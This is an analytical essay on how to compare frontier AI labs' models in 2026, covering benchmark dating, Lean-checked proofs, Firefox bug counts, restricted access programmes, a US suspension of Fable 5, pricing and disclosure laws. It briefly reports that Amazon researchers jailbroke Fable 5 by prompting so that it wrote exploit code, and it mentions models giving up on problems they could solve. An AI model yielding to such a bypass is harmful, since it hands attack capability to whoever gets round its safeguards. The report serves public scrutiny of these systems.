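They also reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169 and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Astra's score was 166 when Lee wrote about it. The new method changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so most of Astra's rise probably came from new or revised test results. Comparing Fable 5.2's score with Astra's old one would have shown a lead of eight points instead of five.

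Fable 5.2's clear lead was brief. Later that month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put the two models roughly level at the top of the ECI. Hong also tried them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A record ECI score ranks a model against other models but doesn't show that it can do a particular job.

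### Which date counts

Whether a model is "ahead of trend" depends on its date as well as its score. Point Estimate used the general availability date for every other model, but had to use the announcement date for Mythos Preview. If the trend line stays fixed, dating a model one month later reduces its lead by one month.

Fable 5 makes it possible to see how much this matters. Anthropic called it a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, and its ECI of 161 is close to Point Estimate's figures for Mythos Preview. It is therefore reasonable to treat Fable 5's launch on June 9 as the date that level of capability became generally available. The table also shows the growth rate since Opus 4.6 was released on February 5, based on the eight-point rise on Anthropic's index.

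| Date used | Position against the all-lab trend | Growth since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 (internal use) | 2.4 to 3.4 months ahead | 154 points a year |
| April 7 (announcement) | 1 to 2 months ahead | 48 points a year |
| June 9 (general availability) | 0.1 to 1.1 months behind | 24 points a year |

The estimate of 154 points a year is absurdly high because it compares Mythos Preview's internal date with Opus 4.6's public one. Using the announcement date is a milder version of the same mistake. If both models are dated by general availability, growth is still faster than Anthropic's earlier 15.7 points a year, but the lead over the rest of the industry disappears.

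Which lab comes first can also depend on whether a chart uses announcements or public releases. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but Fable 5 reached ordinary customers 47 days after GPT-5.5 did. Internal dates would be the fairest way to compare the labs' research, but companies rarely publish them. General availability is the only date that outsiders can establish for nearly every model, but it is a poor guide to cyber capability here because Fable 5's filters blocked much of that capability.

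Comparisons with open-weight models have the same problem, since outsiders usually date those models by the release of their weights. When an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, its lag will be 105 days, or about three and a half months, longer if the count starts with Anthropic's internal use on February 24 rather than on June 9. That is a large difference compared with the eight months by which CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to trail the American frontier.

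Anthropic's latest unreleased model still appears to be ahead of its released models. On December 4, Lifland (2026) cited a new Anthropic post in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*. The post gave an internal model 186.3 on the company's own index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A commenter estimated that the 6.9-point gap was equivalent to about three and a half months of progress, assuming growth of two points a month. At the 15.7 points a year that Anthropic measured before Mythos Preview, it would be more than five months. The same commenter noted that Anthropic's system card had given only 177.12 to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so even scores on Anthropic's own index may not be comparable between documents.

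## Judging an unavailable model by its results

Outsiders can check an internal model's finished work, even though they can't rerun the tests behind its index score. Without access to the model, they can still check whether a proof is correct or whether a claimed software flaw lets someone break the program. In 2026, readers had to rely on this kind of evidence more often because some of the labs' most striking results came from unreleased models.

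### Two gradings of the same Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems, but neither was publicly available at the time.

Google arranged for IMO coordinators to grade its model's answers by the same criteria as students' work, and they awarded 35 points out of 42, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI published its result first and didn't enter the competition. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet.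 Three former IMO medallists independently graded each of OpenAI's proofs and agreed on the scores.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports the main objection, that OpenAI's graders didn't use the official marking guidelines. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, was one of the critics. He had a point, since OpenAI picked its graders and the guidelines determine how many marks an incomplete argument loses. But OpenAI posted the proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again, and a complete proof should get full marks under any sensible guidelines.

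Official grading made Google's score more trustworthy, but it covered only the answers. Google noted that the IMO did not review its system, processes or underlying model. Google had also given Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. Asher (2025) pointed out in a forum for users of the proof language Lean that it was unclear how much computation OpenAI's model had used. So the two models tied under different conditions, and outsiders could see only some of the differences.

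### Two proofs in one week

The problems solved in December 2026 were far harder than Olympiad problems. On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal Claude model. A bounded linear operator is a rule for transforming vectors without stretching them beyond a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space in which lengths and angles make sense) must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long.

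Two days later, OpenAI released six papers by an unnamed internal model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture stated that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matches with the function y = x³. The function is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because its tangent there is vertical. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find just one space that matches the sphere continuously but has no smooth match with it at all.

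Neither model can have copied a published answer, because none existed, so contamination is less of a worry here than with benchmarks.

### Why a checked proof doesn't depend on the model

Both labs also published proofs written in Lean. A small program called a kernel accepts such a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Anyone can download the file and run the check, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or an unavailable model wrote the proof. With a benchmark score, readers have to trust that the named model gave the reported answers under the stated conditions.

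People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and that the proof contains no extra assumptions or unfinished steps. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how an outside group, Go Check Yourself, did this for Anthropic's proof. The group rebuilt the proof in isolation, ran three separately written checkers and found only Lean's standard axioms. It also confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a theorem that didn't specify Hilbert spaces could have been correct but known for decades.

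For OpenAI's disproof, GeekRadar reports that a public build accepted the Lean proof, again with standard axioms and no gaps. The Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper and establishes only one counterexample, while the papers also claim that infinitely many exist. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the lead paper's use of a method that Morrison helped develop, but noted that this route has no Lean proof yet and started a project to write one. The conjecture is false regardless of the route, but mathematicians still have to examine the companion results.

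A human referee can do the same job if the proof is short enough. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians before announcing it, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called it a milestone.

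Machine checking matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to read in full. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found while "working with Claude". Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that it was more than 250,000 pages long, with millions of lines of Lean. Even then, people can have little to check themselves. For an earlier batch of OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

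### What Firefox's 423 fixes measure

Software flaws are the other kind of result that outsiders can check. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. That was nearly 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5, as reported in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The breakdown in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) makes it harder to credit the whole increase to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla split 111 of the fixes "roughly in third", which gives about 37 for each of three groups.

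| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as automated testing with random input | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 fixes, or 73%. The remaining 115 are more than five times the 2025 average, so Mozilla's security work had clearly changed in other ways too. Mozilla credits better techniques as well as better models. It had built its own bug-hunting harness and tried it with Claude Opus 4.6, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Monthly fixes had already risen to 61 in February and 76 in March, according to the counts Willison copied from Mozilla's chart.

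The 271 fixes are strong evidence that the model finds real flaws, since Mozilla's engineers had to repair each one and rated 180 of them high severity. The number doesn't show how many flaws another model would have found with the same harness and budget. Epoch AI mentions the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large codebase, so this claim is only weak evidence that those models could have replaced Mythos Preview. The count also depends on the version used, which Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called "an early version" of Mythos Preview in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

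A controlled test is more useful for comparing models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe asking Opus 4.6 to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. However, both models are Anthropic's, so the result doesn't help compare Anthropic with OpenAI or Google.

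### Flaws that Anthropic couldn't describe yet

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without those details readers had little reason to believe that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic responded in part with cryptographic commitments. It ran each confidential document through SHA-3, a public function that turns any file into a short string called a hash, and published only the hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash or find a different document with the same hash, so once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash.

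Anthropic promised to reveal each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party. Until then, a document's published hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files "could be empty". Anthropic also listed only 15 hashes with the announcement, so even if every document matched its hash, this would have supported only a small part of the claim about thousands of flaws. The wider claim depended more on a sample of 198 reports that hired experts reviewed by hand. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

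The evidence had improved a good deal by November 2, when Anthropic (2026) had a public ledger of 7,349 commitments and had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic engaged those firms, so the 629 flaws that maintainers had patched are better evidence, although that count will lag because patches take time. Withdrawn commitments stay on the ledger, which makes it harder for Anthropic to drop its mistakes quietly. The ledger's dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. The totals also combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models, so they don't show how much the restricted model added.

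### What a finished result leaves out

Readers can't tell from a correct proof or a real flaw how many times the model failed first. Carlini and colleagues were unusually open about this. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. They warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen more findings.

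OpenAI said in the summer that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were 90 failures, for example, the average cost per solution would be up to $20,000. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) is a rare report of a failure. In August, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anyone who later read only about the November proof would have missed this attempt, and there may have been other failed attempts.

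The amount of human help is just as hard to see. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the AES encryption standard. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* put the cost at about $100,000 per discovery. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff directed the work and verified it extensively, and the prompts they published show how hard they pushed the model. One prompt, quoted by Willison (2026), includes the complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". With less persistent users, a rival model might have stopped working on a problem it could have solved.

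Ideas can also come from people outside the lab. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning about a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a question of whether researchers can trust labs' tools with unpublished work. The Lean check cannot settle the dispute, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

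### Two attempts or 2,000

Suppose lab A's model proves a famous conjecture on its second attempt, and lab B's model proves another of similar difficulty on its 2,000th. Each lab publishes one proof, and Lean accepts both. If neither lab mentions its failures, the two announcements look equally impressive.

The simplest estimate of each model's success rate is one in two for A and one in 2,000 for B. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

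P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten attempts at a similar problem, A would have a 99.9% chance of solving it and B a 0.5% chance. At $2,000 per attempt, A's proof cost $4,000 and B's cost $4 million.

These rates are rough because each comes from a single success. A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 98%. Even so, two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided only about 0.2% of the time. Readers would therefore have good reason to think A's model was better at such problems if they knew the number of attempts, but not if they saw only the proofs.

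Lab B might also have tried 2,000 different problems once each. If its model had a one in 2,000 chance of solving each problem, the lab would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one solution, which it could then announce. A lab with enough money can regularly get headlines from a very unreliable model, especially in mathematics, where a computer can discard failed proofs automatically.

B's proof is still an achievement. Someone worried about what a rich lab or government could do with a model should take B nearly as seriously as A, because an attacker may need only one success. The difference between A and B should matter much more to a customer who pays for every attempt.

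A published result therefore sets a minimum for what a lab can achieve with its model, staff and budget combined. It seldom shows which lab is ahead, because that requires knowing how a rival would have done on the same problem with similar resources. The December proofs came two days apart but solved different problems, so they don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal model is better at mathematics. The 2025 Olympiad was a fairer comparison in that respect because both models faced the same six problems, but they tied.

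## Who gets access first, and what it does to competition

Someone can fairly compare two labs' models only if they can use both. In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government had forced two newer Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the government was partly deciding who could use the strongest models.

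### How Anthropic widened access to Mythos

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On June 2, Anthropic added roughly 150 more from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic looked for organisations where a software breach would do the most damage. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

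Choosing defenders this way is sensible, but it favours large organisations and does little for anyone who wants to compare models. Anthropic named safety testers as a priority only for later expansions of access.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later. The safeguards must have been close to ready, since Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Outsiders who planned around the June 2 statement would still have badly misjudged the release date.

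Access to the less filtered models widened more slowly. From August 21, business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They received the findings but could not prompt the model. On October 6, Anthropic opened direct access to applicants in three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

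| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

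Glasswing members move into the top tier, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. The bottom tier is a bigger change because a freelance security researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply for a model that only about 50 organisations had in April. Life scientists have a separate programme.

OpenAI similarly gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme in September, and SiliconANGLE reported that participants would receive $1 billion in credits. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed the release for more safety testing because Astra might reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in its own risk framework. The wider release was due within days but would exclude Astra's strongest cyber abilities, which OpenAI kept for a small group of trusted testers.

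### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

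The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon had close commercial ties to Anthropic, as a Glasswing partner and a seller of Claude through its cloud service.

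Anthropic disputed the factual basis for the suspension. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and was a party to the dispute. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders heard a detailed technical case only from Anthropic.

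Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with clear and transparent rules. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to every developer. This warning is slightly overstated, because developers could still release models with cruder filters that block far more. But Anthropic is right that no current safeguard stops every jailbreak, and a standard that no model can meet leaves a lot to the regulator's discretion.

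On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days offline. Glasswing's foreign members waited longer for Mythos 5.

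The classifier that Anthropic added for the relaunch blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing capacity for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to lift the controls to security commitments. The tests are formally voluntary, but Anthropic offered them while trying to get its best models back on sale.

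### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Government testing before release was already common. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a more formal system within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer such a model for government review and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order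 after delay* (2026) reported that the final text cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version.

The text sets the period at up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. A full review followed by a preview as long as Sol's, which lasted 13 days, would take 43 days.

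Sol's preview began before this system existed. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI proposed which customers would get access, and officials gave feedback on the names (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About 20 organisations had access at first.

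CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the national cyber director took part, and that reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Accounts differ on whether anyone approved that release. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models (both in Axios' *Scoop*).

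### What was ordered and what was voluntary

The official was right about the law, but the government had shut down a competitor's model less than two weeks before it approached OpenAI. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that a company can't really refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. Her argument seems to describe OpenAI's position in June better than the official's does. It also fits Anthropic's experience. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove, and the model went offline under a binding order.

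| Date | Restriction | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview for about 50 partners | Anthropic | None |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone | US government for foreign nationals, Anthropic for the rest | Binding order |
| June 26 | Sol for about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None |
| September 3 | Astra for Daybreak members, for some days | OpenAI | None |
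| October 6 | Top Mythos tier for vetted teams | Anthropic, reviewing with the government | None |

The June export controls no longer apply. Any customer can buy Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 is available to verified applicants, and government review remains voluntary. Officials finished the review framework in August and showed it to a selected group of companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers only closed models and that the government requests versions as close to launch-ready as possible. This request would help anyone comparing models, because the version the government tests should closely match the one customers get.

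But outsiders may never see the test results. A government official would not say how the administration would disclose them or which metrics it would use, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What an untested lead is worth

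Investors can react to a model before they can test it. In March, Fortune reported that Anthropic's internal documents described an unreleased model as far ahead in cyber skills. Investors outside Anthropic could not try the model or rerun any benchmarks, but shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, then fell by between 5% and 11% (Fortune, 2026).

This is good evidence that an unverified claim can hurt other companies, but not that Anthropic gained as much as they lost. A funding round in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, valued the company at $965 billion. That valuation covers the whole business, so it can't show how much the restricted model was worth.

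The effect on customers is harder still to measure. A company that can't get Mythos might plausibly buy Opus, assuming that the lab with the best model also makes the best ordinary products. Anthropic would then gain a sale because of a model the buyer can't use. But a model that powerful can also draw the attention of regulators. Bove saw the risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models again as an obstacle to the company's plans to go public.

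### The partners' head start

Glasswing's first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. This presumably made their software safer, while companies outside the programme had to use weaker models. Anthropic also gave members a price advantage by covering much of their use with credits.

Firms that sell security have more to gain from early access than firms that only use it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, so they could learn how to work with Mythos Preview months before a smaller competitor. The difference in access is well documented, but there are no sales or market-share figures showing how much business it brought them.

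Anthropic also competes in this market. Its Claude Security product got Mythos 5 on August 21, when the partners' products were still "coming soon". A company that wants to sell products built on Mythos now needs separate approval for each one, and products that let customers prompt the model aren't eligible yet.

This rule has a safety purpose, because a customer who can prompt Mythos directly might use it for attacks. Claude Security follows much the same rule and returns findings instead of raw answers. But Anthropic supplies the model, decides which rival products may use it, and sells a competing product itself. A competition regulator would probably want to know how it separates those roles.

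Access also depended on nationality. Glasswing had just expanded to more than 15 countries when the directive arrived, but only US organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26, after a two-week interruption. On July 9, Quartz still described the model as limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

### What rivals and researchers lose

Competing labs and academics lost little from Sol's 13-day preview. Fable 5's suspension was more disruptive because it interrupted work already under way, and Epoch AI had to stop testing the model. The restrictions on Mythos have lasted longest. For most of the time since June, researchers have been able to study a filtered version of the same model, but not the abilities that the filters block.

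The verification programme is of limited help to evaluators. By default, it covers security work on an organisation's own products and systems and independent research into software flaws, but not running a benchmark to publish a comparison with OpenAI. A university team that wanted to test exploit development would also need Red Team Access, which requires evidence of professional offensive work. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by adding a tier for evaluators.

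Smaller developers have a separate complaint about access to the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because those labs had seen the rules and most small and open-source developers had not.

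Small developers were excluded from those conversations, according to news reports, but the effect on the market is still a prediction. Nolan describes arguments that developers of open-weight models may benefit because they face no review, and that they may lose customers who prefer a closed model that appears to have the government's approval. Both could happen at once if cautious buyers such as banks chose the reviewed models and start-ups chose the cheaper open ones.

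### Copying through distillation

Competitors can't distil a model they have no access to, so restricted release protects a lab's investment more completely than a filter does, at least until a public version appears. Anyone with an account can query Fable 5, which is why its safeguards reroute some distillation requests to Opus 4.8 (Hawley, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*). Tools such as Claude Security give intermediate protection, because their users see a suggested patch but none of the model's other output, which leaves a competitor with much less to train on.

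It is hard to tell how well restricting access prevents copying. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was far behind the leading American models in the cyber tests that CAISI and AISI published in July. Restrictions may have kept those abilities from being copied, but Kimi K3's developer could also have had less computing power or concentrated on other skills. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need the developer's training data or the American labs' records of suspicious accounts. Similarities in style or mistakes between two models' answers would be weaker evidence, because both models may have learned from the same public text.

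Limits on distillation also affect honest researchers. Academics often train small models on a larger model's answers because they can't afford to train a large one from scratch. A filter can't easily tell these academics from competitors, since both send many similar requests.

### Leaving the market to a public rival

Holding a model back costs its developer sales. GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and early government tests found the two about equal in cyber skills. A company that wanted those skills in May and wasn't in Glasswing could buy the public version of GPT-5.5 or apply to OpenAI for a less restricted one.

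The summer restrictions shifted this advantage back and forth. From June 12, Anthropic had no Mythos-class model on sale, and GPT-5.5 competed only with Opus 4.8. From July 1 to July 9, Fable 5 was available again while Sol was still in preview. Neither company was solely responsible for its delay, so the order in which their models reached the market is weak evidence of whose research was ahead.

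Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustrated customers across the cyber and technology industries four days after the shutdown. Only contract or usage data would show how many of them moved to OpenAI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A cheaper precaution is to keep a second supplier's model ready, which should help whichever lab is currently behind.

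### The price of restricted models

In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which partners would pay once they had used their credits. In November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, 68% less for each. The table shows the cost of a job that uses one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input/output) | Cost of the job |
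|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 / $125 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 / $30 | $11 |
| Fable 5.1, September | $10 / $50 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | $16 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | $16 |

The costs of real jobs would differ more than this, because one model may need several times as many tokens as another. Vetted customers no longer pay extra, since the table lists Mythos 5.2 at the same price as the public Fable 5.2.

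The timing of the price reduction fits several explanations, so competition may not account for all of it. Sol was much cheaper than Mythos Preview, and OpenAI described it as competitive on one exploit test, which gave Anthropic good reason to cut its price. But Mythos 5.2 is also a different model and may cost less to run, and the high price in April may have helped to ration scarce computing capacity.

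### The case for holding models back

Defenders used the time they got, but by November 2, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. According to Anthropic, finding a flaw is now quicker than verifying the report, writing a fix and distributing it, which people still have to do. The slow patching supports giving defenders a head start, but it also suggests that a few weeks was far too short. The window may also have been shorter than the six to 12 months that Anthropic was still forecasting on June 2, since OpenAI previewed Sol 24 days later.

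A second reply is that the delays were short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 just 63 days later, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from a handful of users to a public version. Fable 5's suspension lasted 19 days and Sol's preview lasted 13. Such delays hardly matter to a company signing an annual contract, but they matter much more for claims to lead, because a lead can be brief. Fable 5.2 held first place on one science benchmark for only eight days.

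Anthropic could also have said nothing about Mythos Preview, which its staff had used for six weeks before the announcement. Outsiders would then have had no way to compare it with other models. After the announcement, the public learned the model's scores, known weaknesses and bad behaviour during testing from the system card, and governments got a model to test. These benefits strongly support announcing a restricted model, but they are a weaker reason to rank it against products on sale, because Anthropic could have published the same results without a comparison table.

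OpenAI objected to the government's role in the access process. When it announced Sol, it argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the cyber defenders it was meant to help. OpenAI complied with the request because it thought this was the fastest route to a broad release, and a release 13 days later suggests it was right. It evidently has no objection to staged releases in general, since it chose a limited first step for Astra in September after its own risk assessment. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan share its worry about government control, because an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials favour one company over another.

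### What disclosure laws require

Developers now have less freedom to stay silent about their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model by the time they make it available to a third party for use. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Invited partners are third parties, so the requirement appears to cover a release like Glasswing's even though the public can't use the model. It doesn't cover access given mainly for evaluation. For models that stay inside the company, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, but the public doesn't automatically see it.

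Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply when a company places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether for payment or free. Supplying a model to European partners for commercial use would probably qualify, but purely internal use generally would not. The developer must publish a summary of the model's training content and keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. If the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks, the developer must also evaluate it and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before any release.

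New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

These three laws are about safety and don't address most of the problems with comparing labs' models. None of them requires a developer to publish benchmark scores, identify the checkpoint behind a score or let a competitor rerun a test, so a lab could comply with all three and still claim a lead that nobody outside can check.
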